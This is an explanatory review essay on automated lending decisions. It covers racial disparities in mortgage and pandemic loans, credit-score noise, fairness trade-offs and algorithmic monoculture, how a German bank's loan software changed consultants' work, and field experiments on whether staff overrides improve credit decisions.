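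Lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential federal data to estimate how much of such gaps came from lenders treating similar people differently. Differences in measured risk explained most of the gaps. After accounting for credit scores, debts, loan size and the automated recommendation, they found that lenders refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than comparable white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. A well-known study of the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Automated underwriting spread between the two periods, but there were also decades of fair-lending enforcement, so the decline cannot all be attributed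 to the software.

Even the remaining 2 points may reflect risks missing from the data, such as low savings, rather than prejudice. The gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at the strict ones, as would happen if strict lenders were reacting to those risks.

Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found that an unexplained approval gap of 2.4 points against Black applicants at the start of the month falls to about zero by the end. Hidden risk does not easily explain this change. Applications arrive evenly through the month, but about half of all mortgages close in its last week. The change is larger for loan officers who have recently lent little and at firms that tend to lose weak performers. Black applicants more often have to refile papers or clear up credit errors, and officers seem to put more work into these files as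 their own deadline approaches.

The data record when a loan closed, not when the lender approved it, so borrowers' choice of closing date explains some of the pattern. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that it explains less than half, and probably about a quarter. They also found that the loan officer's identity explained roughly twice as much additional variation in decisions as the lender's. This variation persists even though nearly everyone in the market uses automated underwriting, because officers can still choose whose paperwork to follow up on, even if they cannot change the software's rules.

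Comparisons of online and traditional lenders also need care. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues' *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era* found that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference, according to the NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. Bhutta and colleagues object that the study did not account for credit scores and other important measures of risk. The study also found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on home-purchase loans and 0.036 points more on refinancing. Algorithmic lenders had smaller price gaps but still had them, according to the summary in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026).

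### Pandemic loans

The US government's Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, removed the problem of hidden risk for lenders. The government set the size of each loan according to the firm's payroll and guaranteed the full amount, so lenders had no reason to care whether a business would repay. But they still had to choose whom to serve first, because some received 100 or even 1,000 times their usual number of applications.

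Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated business owners' race from their names and locations. Financial technology lenders, which had the most automated processing, made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned businesses, compared with 3.3% at small banks. Much of that difference reflects the size and location of the firms each served. Some small banks handed their processing to a software company partway through the programme, which allows a better comparison. The percentage of their loans that went to Black-owned firms had been 4.4%, and it rose by 6 points relative to similar banks that did not automate. With controls for loan size, location and industry, the increase was still 4.3 points.

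The loan marketplace Lendio provided another test by sending about 280,000 completed applications to lenders more or less at random. Black-owned firms did as well as others when their applications went to financial technology lenders. When their applications went to conventional lenders, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that lender and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from anyone. The effect of automating a bank was also larger in places with more racial animus, which Howell and colleagues assessed using measures that included internet searches and bias tests.

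This is strong evidence that staff disadvantaged some applicants when they chose whose file to process. But the software read documents and checked payrolls rather than predicting default. A scorecard that predicts default can give unequal results for reasons that never arose in the programme.

### A rule that is wrong for everyone it covers

Main Finance's system learned from customers' repayment records. After large numbers of refugees arrived in Germany in 2015, it found that recent arrivals to the country defaulted more often. This led to a new criterion under which the system refused anyone who had lived in Germany for less than six months. The management board of the company that supplied the system had to approve the criterion, and did.

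The pattern may well have been real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of newcomers default, 5% of other applicants do, and the bank can afford 8%. Refusing every newcomer then makes sense for the bank on average, although 85 of every 100 people it refuses would have repaid. The bank refuses a newly arrived nurse with a permanent hospital contract just as it refuses a newcomer with no income. If one wary consultant had turned her down, she could have tried another, but under the rule every consultant has to refuse her until her six months are up. The bank also won't notice if next year's newcomers are safer borrowers, because it lends them nothing.

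A defender of fixed rules can fairly reply that this rule was written down and somebody had to approve it. If hundreds of consultants had each privately grown suspicious of refugees, no board would have voted on it and no researcher could have reported it. But only people who can read an explicit rule can scrutinise it. Strich and colleagues say that the system's algorithms were verifiable, as European law required, but that only a few people at the supplier knew them, and no managers or consultants at the bank did.

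### Thin files

A uniform rule can also be less accurate for some applicants than for others, even if it has no criterion as blunt as the residence rule. Some applicants have little credit history, such as one credit card and two years of records, which lenders call a thin file. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) combined credit records for 50 million Americans with data on their mortgages and backgrounds. They estimated how risky refused mortgage applicants were by checking whether they later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. They found that a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority and low-income mortgage applicants.

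Their model of lending shows why noise matters. A lender that knows a score is unreliable should give it less weight and assume that the applicant is closer to average:

best estimate = average + r × (score − average), where r = v ÷ (v + n)

Here v is the variance in applicants' true creditworthiness and n is the variance of the random error in their scores. Suppose the average score is 220, the cut-off is 250 and an applicant scores 265. If n is a quarter of v, then r is 0.8 and the best estimate is 256, enough for approval. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the random error is 2.2 times as high for minority applicants. That multiplies n by 4.84, cuts r to about 0.45 and lowers the estimate to 240. The lender would therefore refuse a second applicant who also scored 265 but had a less informative file, even though it applied the same formula to both.

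Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and tried advanced machine learning with hundreds of variables, but the difference in accuracy between groups hardly narrowed. The problem was in the credit records, where short or sparse histories, past defaults and a lack of variety in loan types explained about half of the difference. In their simulations, equally precise scores would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. Refusals also keep records thin, because people need to borrow to build a history of repayment. The wider data that Bauer and colleagues describe may help these applicants, including the refugees whom Main Finance's rule excluded.

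### Same cut-off, different approval rates

Consistent treatment means that two applicants with the same relevant facts get the same answer. Equal outcomes means that groups of applicants, such as men and women or Black and white borrowers, get approved at the same rate. A lender can achieve the first completely and miss the second by a wide margin, as this invented example with a cut-off of 250 shows:

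| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score 250 or more, so approved | 700 | 500 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 35 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| All applicants who would repay | 900 | 850 |
| Of these, approved | 665 (74%) | 475 (56%) |

The lender in this table applies the same cut-off to everyone, and approved borrowers in both groups default equally often. Group B's approval rate is still 20 percentage points lower because fewer of its members reach 250. They may have lower incomes or shorter credit histories, possibly because of past discrimination in jobs or housing. The last row is harder to defend, because people who would repay are much less likely to get the loan if they are in group B than if they are in group A. The lender could equalise the approval rates by setting a lower cut-off for group B, but it would then treat people with the same score differently.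 It could also look for better data or other factors.

Lending models can favour some groups even when they don't use sensitive attributes. American mortgage software may not use race or stand-ins for it such as neighbourhood, yet Bhutta and colleagues found that it recommended approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants, who on average had lower credit scores and higher debts. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) built models without sensitive attributes from 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. With logistic regression, the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 0.67 times that of other applicants. A neural network predicted default better but lowered the ratio to 0.58.

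More accurate models may widen some gaps and narrow others. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites work on US mortgages by Fuster and colleagues, which found that machine learning increased disparities in credit outcomes between racial groups, largely because a flexible model finds patterns that a simple one misses. Bhutta and colleagues cite the same work as finding that better prediction could slightly reduce gaps in refusals. Both findings can be true because a lender may approve more people from a group while charging them higher rates.

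Being able to test a rule is valuable here. Alcarva retrained the logistic model with more weight on some past applicants, which raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered the score on the 100-point ranking measure by 1.1 points. One lender's data cannot show that the loss is always this small, but nobody could run such a trial on a staff of loan officers at all. Software also makes it simple to detect prejudice that automation has not removed, because testers can change one fact in an application and compare the results. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at Lehigh University gave commercial language models loan applications that were identical except for race. The models recommended refusing more of the Black applicants and charging them higher interest.

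American lenders have been testing for discrimination in this way for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around the field. They found that lenders check for discrimination more routinely than companies in most other industries, but differ widely in how they do it and in how hard they look for an alternative model with smaller gaps. Being able to test a rule therefore does not ensure that a lender tests it well. Black and colleagues credit bank supervisors for much of the testing that does happen.

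### When many lenders use the same model

An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can usually try another. Suppose three lenders each refuse 20% of good borrowers by mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of good borrowers. If they share a model and a cut-off, all three will refuse the same 20%, which is 25 times as many, even though no lender has become less accurate.

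Researchers call the use of one system by many lenders algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites Creel and Hellman's view that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them, even if the shared system is accurate overall. Sharing a system might also hurt lenders. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that decisions can get worse on average when everyone adopts one algorithm, even without a sudden shock, because a second decision-maker no longer adds an independent judgement. The argument fits hiring, where firms compete for a limited number of candidates, better than lending, where a bank can approve everyone who qualifies. A shock would make matters worse, because lenders that rely on similar models will tend to make bad loans at the same time.

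Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes applicants more likely to be rejected everywhere. The arithmetic above overstates the advantage of separate human underwriters, because three underwriters who read the same credit bureau file would make related mistakes. It is also uncertain how widely lenders share models. In hiring data, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) identified 142 pairs of employers with at least one model in common, but the effect was small because very few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

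People who shop around for a mortgage are much more likely to be assessed by the same software twice, because so many American lenders use Desktop Underwriter or Loan Product Advisor. Lenders' decisions still differ because many add stricter requirements of their own, and an applicant who fails one lender's extra requirements may succeed elsewhere. Shopping around helps much less if the software itself has rated the applicant as too risky.

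## What happens to loan staff who can no longer decide?

A rule that treats every applicant alike leaves loan officers with nothing to decide. The fullest account of how this affects their work is Strich and colleagues' study of Main Finance, the German bank whose consultants lost their say over small loans. The bank is a group of about 900 institutions with more than 9,000 branches and 135,000 employees. Main Finance and CleverLoan, the system that decides in the consultants' place, are both pseudonyms.

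The researchers held 64 interviews between January and December 2019, with 39 loan consultants who used CleverLoan, 14 managers at the bank and 11 people at the company that supplied the system. They also attended meetings and read internal reports. Consultants described how their work had changed, what they had gained and lost, and how they now saw their profession. Interviews can reveal reactions that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot show how common those reactions are. The consultants also described their earlier work from memory, and the researchers did not hear from anyone who had quit over the change.

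### From four weeks to a few minutes

Main Finance used lending software long before CleverLoan took over decisions from its loan consultants. The supplier's first tool recommended a decision, which consultants could change or ignore. The version launched in 2017 made the whole decision on small private loans, most of them unsecured loans for cars, holidays or home improvements. Consultants could no longer change or ignore the software's decisions on these loans.

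Main Finance had four reasons for automating this far: competition from online banks, high defaults, falling profits on small loans, and a surplus of front-desk staff alongside a shortage of consultants. The last explains much of what followed. The bank wanted to keep its service employees and move receptionists into loan consulting, so it needed a version of the job they could learn quickly.

Strich and colleagues' example of Sarah and her customer Tim shows how the process changed:

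| Stage | Before CleverLoan | With CleverLoan |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | Tim explains what he needs, and Sarah lists the documents to bring | Sarah types Tim's details into set fields and requests a decision |
| Checks | Two weeks later Sarah reads the documents, and another department verifies them | The system consults the bank's records and outside databases |
| Decision and terms | Sarah decides, partly on her own view of Tim | The system decides within minutes |
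| If Tim objects to a refusal | Sarah can reconsider | Sarah has to refuse, even if Tim offers to pay more interest |
| If Tim gets the loan | He signs a week later and has the money after five more days | He has the money the same day |

### One job, two kinds of staff

Before CleverLoan, loan consultants needed special training and long experience, and had a good deal of freedom. Consultants from that time remembered themselves as "creative artists" and problem solvers who helped families build houses. One compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. With CleverLoan, they filled in the fields on the screen, had nowhere to enter anything else they knew about the customer, and passed on the system's answer. Most felt the system had reduced them to data entry assistants.

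Other consultants had come from the front desk or reception, where they welcomed customers and filled in transfer forms, or had only recently joined the bank. They could do the new job after a short training course. They liked the work and saw themselves as proper consultants who accompanied customers through the loan. The fixed fields that frustrated their experienced colleagues reassured them that they had not forgotten a consent form or a legal step.

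Both groups had the same job description and used the same software, so the difference must lie largely in what each had before. A former receptionist compared the job with the front desk, and a veteran compared it with the old authority to lend. Strich and colleagues noticed this split while analysing the interviews. They do not report how many of the 39 consultants were in each group, so the study doesn't show whether more staff gained or lost.

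### How the experienced consultants held on to their profession

Strich and colleagues found four ways in which experienced consultants protected their sense of being professionals. One was to approach customers before they asked for anything, which the researchers call foresighted consulting. CleverLoan alerts consultants when a customer misses payments, runs up unplanned expenses or applies for a loan elsewhere. After an alert that a customer had applied to another bank, one consultant invited the customer in, offered to combine all their loans on better terms, and won the business for Main Finance. This work takes some knowledge of debts and contracts, so experienced staff could use what they knew. Foresighted consulting also means offering credit to people who may already be short of money, and the researchers did not ask customers whether it had helped them.

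Experienced consultants also sold a wider range of products. CleverLoan saved them time and showed them how much more a customer could borrow, and they used this to bring up savings plans, investments or provision for illness and retirement. They did so partly to move the conversation from the loan to subjects where their advice still counted.

Some consultants went further and altered the data they entered so that the system would give a different answer. One suggested that consultants did this when a customer seemed nice, and perhaps also from a half-conscious wish to regain an ability they had lost. The supplier responded with software that looks for suspicious patterns. Its former chief executive said the company could see when a consultant changed an entry after a refusal, and knew that some of these changes corrected honest mistakes. It usually let a single consultant's case pass but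 stepped in when it found a cluster of cases in one branch.

Consultants who alter entries regain discretion but hide its use. This is worse than overriding the system openly, which leaves a record and lets a manager ask for the reason. An altered file seems to follow the rule, so the bank cannot tell compassion from favouritism or even know that anyone used judgement. False entries could also mislead a system that learns from repayment records. Employees at Main Finance tried to game the software even though they did not understand it, which earlier research had suggested would make them less inclined to try.

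The last response, which Strich and colleagues call self-elevation, was to insist on being better than the newcomers. One experienced consultant said the new colleagues would be helpless if the system went offline. That may well be true, but nobody compared the two groups' work, and people who have just lost their special position have an obvious motive for saying so.

### How the newcomers grew into the role

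Loan staff who were new to the job had no earlier authority to defend and wanted to feel competent. When a customer objected to a refusal, they pointed to the system, which Strich and colleagues call responsibility transfer. One newcomer found it "much nicer" to show the customer the result and stay out of the argument.

They also relied on the guideline that CleverLoan produces for each conversation, which includes illustrations, explanations and suggested products. With it, they could run consultations they didn't have the background for, although some struggled when a customer wanted a more convincing reason for a refusal.

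Loan staff who got stuck could ask the supplier's staff for help by live chat or video. Before the supplier added this option, many had kept quiet for fear of looking incompetent. The feature let them get an answer without leaving the customer and without colleagues knowing they had asked.

The chat probably makes it harder for new employees to learn about lending, though the effect would not show for years. They would once have taken such questions to an experienced consultant in the branch and picked up something about lending along the way. The supplier's staff can explain how to use the software, but new employees now have less reason to learn what the veterans know.

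### Authority

Strich and colleagues study professional role identity, or how members of a profession answer the questions "What do I do?" and "Who am I?" A consultant who says the system took away the profession may mean the authority to decide, the skill the work requires, the respect it brings or the responsibility for how a loan turns out. Losing one of these does not always mean losing the others, and the quality of the evidence varies greatly between them.

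The loss of authority is certain, because it follows from how CleverLoan works, and managers, consultants and the supplier all described it the same way. Only the experienced group lost it, since the former service staff had never decided on loans. The loss was limited to small private loans, although Main Finance planned to use AI for commercial loans, construction finance and securities as well.

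Not all lenders elsewhere have taken away staff authority so completely. At the German lenders that Züger and colleagues studied, risk analysts still decide the unclear cases. These analysts are specialists whom the customer may never meet.

British bank managers lost their authority over a longer period. *The computer says no*, a study of British branch banking from 1960 to 2010, draws on 32 interviews, mostly with retired managers from Midland, HSBC and Barclays. They recalled that credit scores were only advice at first and that overriding them gradually became harder. One Barclays manager tried to stop personal loans that the score had approved, because he knew the customers' histories and doubted they could afford the repayments. The bank told him off and said his reasons were not relevant.

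### Skill

Experienced consultants who complain of deskilling may mean that the job no longer requires much skill, or that people are losing skills they once had. The interviews support the first claim well. Both groups said the work had become easy, and a manager at Main Finance said even poorly trained employees could now grant a loan. Moving service staff into the job would have been impossible if it still required much skill.

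The evidence that people lost abilities is much weaker. *Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making* (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020) describes the same bank for an audience of managers. According to a summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Benbya, Davenport and Pachidi, 2020), senior managers believed that employees had lost critical thinking and expertise. Züger and colleagues also list gradual loss of skill as a known risk of working with automated systems. But these are managers' impressions and a general warning. Nobody tested the consultants on old loan files to see whether their judgement had got worse, and the interviews took place only about two years after the 2017 launch.

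A bank can lose the skill of judging applications when its veterans retire and their replacements have never judged one. Strich and colleagues point out that staff without this knowledge cannot question a wrong decision, so errors in the system may go unnoticed. Suppose a software update starts treating a common kind of bonus as irregular income. A veteran might wonder why so many sound customers were suddenly being refused, but someone who had only followed the guideline would have nothing to compare the refusals with.

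### Status

Experienced consultants at Main Finance felt less respected than before. One thought the board now valued IT consultants more highly, but said this was only a personal perception. The researchers did not survey colleagues or customers, so the study is good evidence of how consultants felt but weak evidence of what others thought of them. Some of the loss was relative, because former receptionists now had the same title, which raised their standing and made the title less exclusive.

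In British banks, a manager's lending limit was almost like a military rank. A former Midland and HSBC manager remembered being allowed to lend £100,000 on his own authority when the manager of a nearby rival bank could lend £30,000, and only with a credit score. Managers who lost the authority to sign had usually made bad or fraudulent loans, and the daily circular announced their transfers to the whole bank. When the banks later moved business lending to central offices, managers who had done nothing wrong also lost this authority, which had previously been a disgrace.

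Yet the same managers mostly accepted scoring for personal loans, and some thought it predicted repayment better than they did. They took pride in business lending, and most objected when scoring was extended to it. The comparison suggests that automation hurts staff most when it takes over the part of the job that earns them respect. For the consultants at Main Finance, that part was apparently small private loans.

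The British evidence has weaknesses too. Most of the managers volunteered after seeing a notice in a bank's retirement magazine, and they were recalling events from decades earlier. Their banks also imposed sales targets and closed branches in the same period, so scoring was only one cause of the managers' decline.

Consultants in the German study kept their jobs. German law often prevents employers from dismissing people or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks, and Main Finance did not intend to lay anyone off. British managers had less protection. Before its merger with Lloyds in 1995, the British bank TSB cut 2,000 managers' posts as it put its branches into groups of eight to ten under one senior manager and moved back-office work to processing centres. Loan staff who expect similar cuts may react to a new system with more fear, or with more obedience, than the consultants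 at Main Finance did.

### Responsibility

Some employees were glad to lose responsibility. One former service employee at Main Finance said that the system makes the decision and "thus you can't actually make mistakes." A British manager had noticed years earlier that the branch was protected if a scored loan went bad, because the loan had passed the score when the bank made it. A subsidiary of the Bank of Scotland presented this protection to its employees as a selling point when it introduced scoring in the 1980s.

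Staff benefit from this relief. An employee who approves a loan on personal judgement may have to answer for it if the borrower stops paying, and someone who moved from reception after a short course would find that judgement hard to defend. It is also fair that people with no say in a decision are not blamed for it.

For other staff, the same change meant losing something they cared about. A retired Midland and HSBC manager believed he had a duty of care to customers, which included refusing loans they could not afford. He tried to shield customers and staff from the bank's own policies, until the bank told him this was not his job.

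Bank employees in the United States have described a less comfortable position than that of the newcomers at Main Finance. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems, including five bank employees who use automated underwriting (a loan officer, two bankers and two branch managers). The system approved or refused the loan, and the employees had to tell the customer. One pointed out that customers ask the person in front of them, not the system, why they were refused. The branch managers remembered bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, where their experience suggested that the system had missed something important. They had few ways to record such circumstances or change the result.

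Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that the system now makes the decision but the employee still has to answer for it. The relief that newcomers felt at Main Finance doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two groups were mostly talking about different responsibilities. A lender can hold an employee responsible for a loan that goes bad, and a customer can hold the same employee responsible for a refusal. Automation largely removes the first responsibility, but the second remains unless the customer accepts that the employee had no choice.

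Five people are too few to show how American loan staff feel in general, and Lee and colleagues recruited them through university mailing lists and workplace flyers. The interviews took place no later than 2024, when the researchers published the other half of the same sessions. The study's six doctors had the final say over their software's suggestions, and their main concern was how to check these against their own judgement. The contrast with the bank staff fits the idea that authority shapes what employees need from a system, but it could equally come from the difference between the two industries, since every doctor had authority and none of the bank staff did.

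Employees are worst off when they have no influence on the decision and are still blamed for it. Züger and colleagues warn against adding a person to an automated process so that somebody can be held liable. The newcomers at Main Finance could feel relieved because the bank openly treated the decision as the system's.

### What managers can do

Main Finance was satisfied enough with CleverLoan to plan similar systems for other business. But Strich and colleagues publish no figures for the fall in defaults or the rise in profits, so nobody outside the bank can weigh the financial gains against the loss of expertise.

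According to Benbya and colleagues' summary, the companion paper advises managers to limit the harm by making sure employees can still understand and reflect on the lending process, and by guiding them through the change in their roles. It also advises them to make the system as transparent as possible and to reconsider which customer groups it excludes, which at Main Finance would include people who had just moved to Germany. Strich and colleagues add that experienced consultants could give broader financial advice and train new staff. They also recommend explaining a system's purpose early, because many consultants saw CleverLoan as a demotion although the bank had no plans to replace them. HIIG recommends regular training, particularly for risk analysts, so that staff can question a system's limits.

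None of these studies tested whether the advice works, and some of it conflicts with the reasons for buying the system. Main Finance adopted CleverLoan partly because it could not find enough people who could judge a loan. Teaching every consultant to do so would cost much of what the bank had saved, and the consultants would have no chance to use the skill. A short course on how the system works is cheaper, but it would not give a former receptionist the experience to recognise a bad decision.

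A bank could preserve the skill by letting some experienced consultants keep judging a share of applications in full, as the risk analysts at other German lenders do with unclear cases, and by having newcomers learn from them. Most consultants would still have no authority over loans, but the bank would have people who could tell when the system was going wrong. Whether that is worth their salaries depends on how often their judgement is better than the system's.

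## Do decisions get better when staff may overrule the system?

A bank that still employs people who can judge a loan has to decide whether they may overrule the system. Employees can improve on the system's decisions only if they know or notice something it missed. An important fact may have no field on the form, like the severance pay of the German couple whose bank had recorded the husband as having no income. An input may be wrong because the credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name or somebody has typed 310 instead of 3,100. Or the inputs may be correct but misleading. Missed payments during a long hospital stay are probably a weaker sign of how someone will pay next year than missed payments in an ordinary year, but the system may have too few such cases to learn from.

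The authority to overrule the system also lets employees make decisions worse. It brings back the favouritism, prejudice and inconsistency that a fixed rule is meant to prevent, and an employee who is two loans short of a monthly target may approve a weak one.

### What an override has to earn

Suppose that a good loan earns the bank 600 and a bad one loses it 4,000. If p is the share of borrowers who default, lending breaks even when the profit on the good loans equals the loss on the bad ones:

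600 × (1 − p) = 4,000 × p, so p = 600 ÷ 4,600, or about 13%

Now suppose that loan officers approve 30 applicants whom the system refused. If 3 of them default, the bank earns 27 × 600 and loses 3 × 4,000, which leaves a gain of 4,200. If 5 default, it earns 25 × 600 and loses 5 × 4,000, a net loss of 5,000. The officers can be right about 25 people out of 30 and still cost the bank money. (The 25 who got a loan and repaid it would probably take a different view of the overrides.)

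The break-even rate also applies when an officer turns down applicants whom the system approved. The bank saves 4,000 by refusing an applicant who would have defaulted and forgoes 600 by refusing one who would have repaid, so the refusals pay only if at least 4 of every 30 refused applicants would have defaulted. If 5% of the system's approvals default, 30 picked at random would include only one or two future defaulters. An officer therefore has to be fairly good at identifying them for the refusals to benefit the bank.

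Luck makes it hard to tell which officers are good at overriding the system. If each of the 30 borrowers had a 13% chance of defaulting, there would usually be between 2 and 6 defaults, so a manager who praises the officer with 3 defaults and reprimands the one with 5 may be responding to chance. It would take roughly 400 overrides to distinguish with any confidence between an officer whose chosen borrowers default at a rate of 10% and one who only breaks even. At an override rate of 2%, that means about 20,000 applications.

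### Refused applicants have no repayment record

Even a bank with thousands of overrides can check only some of them, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them:

| | Employee approves | Employee refuses |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends approval | The bank sees whether the borrower repays | The bank does not find out |
| System recommends refusal | The bank sees whether the borrower repays | The bank does not find out |

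The bank can count the defaults among people whom staff approved against the system's advice. It cannot do the same for people whom staff refused against that advice, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. This is the missing-outcome problem, and it makes wrongful refusals hard to count, whether staff or the system made them. An officer's default rate leaves these refusals out, so it will look excellent if the officer refuses nearly everybody.

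The bank may also misread the overrides it can check. If the 30 applicants whom officers approved after the system refused them default at 10%, those loans made money, but the bank cannot conclude that the system's cut-off is too strict. The officers chose those 30 for a reason, and the applicants they did not approve may be much riskier.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. Blattner and Nelson used refused applicants' other debts, and Dobbie and colleagues used differences between lenient and strict examiners. The most direct solution is to lend to everyone for a while, as a microloan website in Asia did in an experiment with more than 5,200 applications. Lenders can afford this with very small loans, but hardly with mortgages.

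### Suppliers who could adjust a credit line

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a large randomised test of discretion in trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets a business customer pay later. The researchers worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers for suppliers and had Costello on its advisory board. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late, and the software then recommends a credit line, the most that the supplier should let that customer owe. The experiment covered 428 suppliers with close to 500,000 customers. From 30 November 2018, a random half of the suppliers could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended line, and Credit2B told them to do so if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw the recommendation without a slider.

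Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the model's recommendation, and the credit they gave differed from it by 62% on average. But many needed a credit report to get a loan approved internally, and the slider let them change the figure in that report, which made departures easier. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, rather than people with software. Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendation by 18% more than the others did. They did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

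On the whole, staff seem to have chosen well. Late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. But the improvement came mainly from private firms with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. The model presumably had the least data about these firms. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media.

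Late payments got worse among customers that had many suppliers competing for their business. The suppliers may have accepted that risk on purpose, because total orders also grew by 68% more for those with the slider. The new business may outweigh the losses from late payment, which a count of defaults alone would not show. The published article, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports lower credit risk and more orders, with stronger effects in competitive markets and for customers without social media accounts.

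Missing outcomes matter less here than in most lending because a supplier chooses how much credit to give, rather than just approving or refusing it. Most customers keep some credit and therefore have a payment record. Costello and colleagues treated customers who disappeared from the data as refused, although some may just have ordered nothing that month. Including these presumed refusals made the effects slightly larger.

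The experiment followed payments for only two months, and its main measure counted a bill as late if it was up to 30 days overdue, which is much less serious than losing 4,000 on a bad loan. Suppliers also know their customers unusually well, from regular orders and sometimes visits to the premises. A branch employee who has met an applicant once has much less information to use when setting a slider.

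### Loan officers with the last word

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies ordinary loans made by a small-business lender in Zhejiang province, China. The lender relied on loan officers until 2020 and on a fully automated system from 2021 to mid-2023. It then hired new officers and gave them the final decision. It made this change because the system refused so many applicants that the business struggled to grow, not because the system predicted badly. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky applicants enough to cover the expected losses.

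The system now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even for applicants it recommends refusing. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the customer officer who handled the application. After the meeting, the loan officer decides.

The officers often overruled the system. It had recommended refusing 61% of the roughly 18,500 loans from 2024 that Chen and colleagues analysed. The officers also lent more than the system suggested (an average of 162,000 yuan against 127,000), for longer (25 months against 17) and at lower interest (14.5% against 18.2%).

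The researchers estimate that these choices made slightly less money than the system's terms would have, at 13,153 yuan per loan against 13,377. The officers' contribution averaged −0.5% of the loan amount, but the median was about zero, and the officers did better than the system on 52% of the loans. A minority of very bad loans pulled the average down.

Nobody borrowed on the system's terms, so to estimate the −0.5%, Chen and colleagues had to assume that each borrower would have repaid the same share of a usually smaller, more expensive loan. Some borrowers would surely have gone elsewhere at 18%, and others might have struggled to pay. For the 61% of loans that the system recommended refusing, following its advice would have meant no loan. The estimate compares two sets of loan terms, so it doesn't show whether overruling those refusals was profitable. The loans that only the officer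 approved did earn less than the ones that both the officer and the system approved. The data also leave out everyone the officers refused, including good customers the system would have accepted.

The study is more informative about when officers did well or badly. The table gives the difference in their contribution to profit, as a percentage of the loan, between decisions with each feature and decisions without it:

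| Feature of the decision | Difference |
|---|---|
| The borrower's family offers support | +0.9 |
| The officer notes an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| The officer writes long comments | +0.5 |
| The borrower already has loans from other lenders | −1.4 |
| The officer and the borrower come from the same place | −1.1 |
| The officer charges no more than the customer officer proposed | −0.9 |
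| The officer has fallen behind colleagues in approvals | −0.7 |
| The officer has little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| The officer decides in the last working hour on Friday | −0.6 |

The comments show some of what a half-hour conversation can add. One officer wrote that a client was the plaintiff in a pending court case. Another had seen proof that a client's old cases were settled and closed. Software that records only whether a client has a lawsuit would treat both clients like borrowers whose creditors were suing them.

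The lender also put its officers under pressure by showing everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen in their meeting room and basing bonuses mostly on how many loans an officer approved. In July 2024 the company started giving equal weight to the default rate of each officer's loans over the previous 12 months. After that, shared origins and Friday afternoons no longer had a measurable effect, and explanations, family support and long comments became more useful. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues still did worse. Complicated files and tiredness harmed decisions more than before, perhaps because the officers were now trying harder on every case.

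These are correlations, and the calculation may overstate what the officers contributed. They usually lent more than the system suggested, and a larger loan earns more if the borrower repays. Anything associated with repayment, such as a helpful family, will therefore look like the officer's contribution, even if the officer ignored it. The change in bonuses is better evidence, but it happened at one company and affected everyone there at once.

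### Committees that receive a score

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2015) reports an experiment in which Paravisini and Schoar gave a score to people who already had discretion, at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to very small firms. Few of these firms have audited accounts, so loan officers gather the figures themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then discusses the application for about five minutes.

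For four months in eight branches, a research assistant's computer randomly assigned each of about 1,400 applications to one of three procedures. The committee either decided without a score, saw the score before deciding, or made a provisional decision knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards.

Committees without a score failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications, which they passed to a regional manager or sent back for more information. Scores reduced such cases by about 42%. About three quarters of this improvement appeared in the provisional decisions, which committees made before seeing the score. Once they saw it, they almost never changed their minds. The score could not have given them much new information, because the bank calculated it from the same file the committees already had. Apparently, committee members used what they already knew because they expected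 a score that everyone would see.

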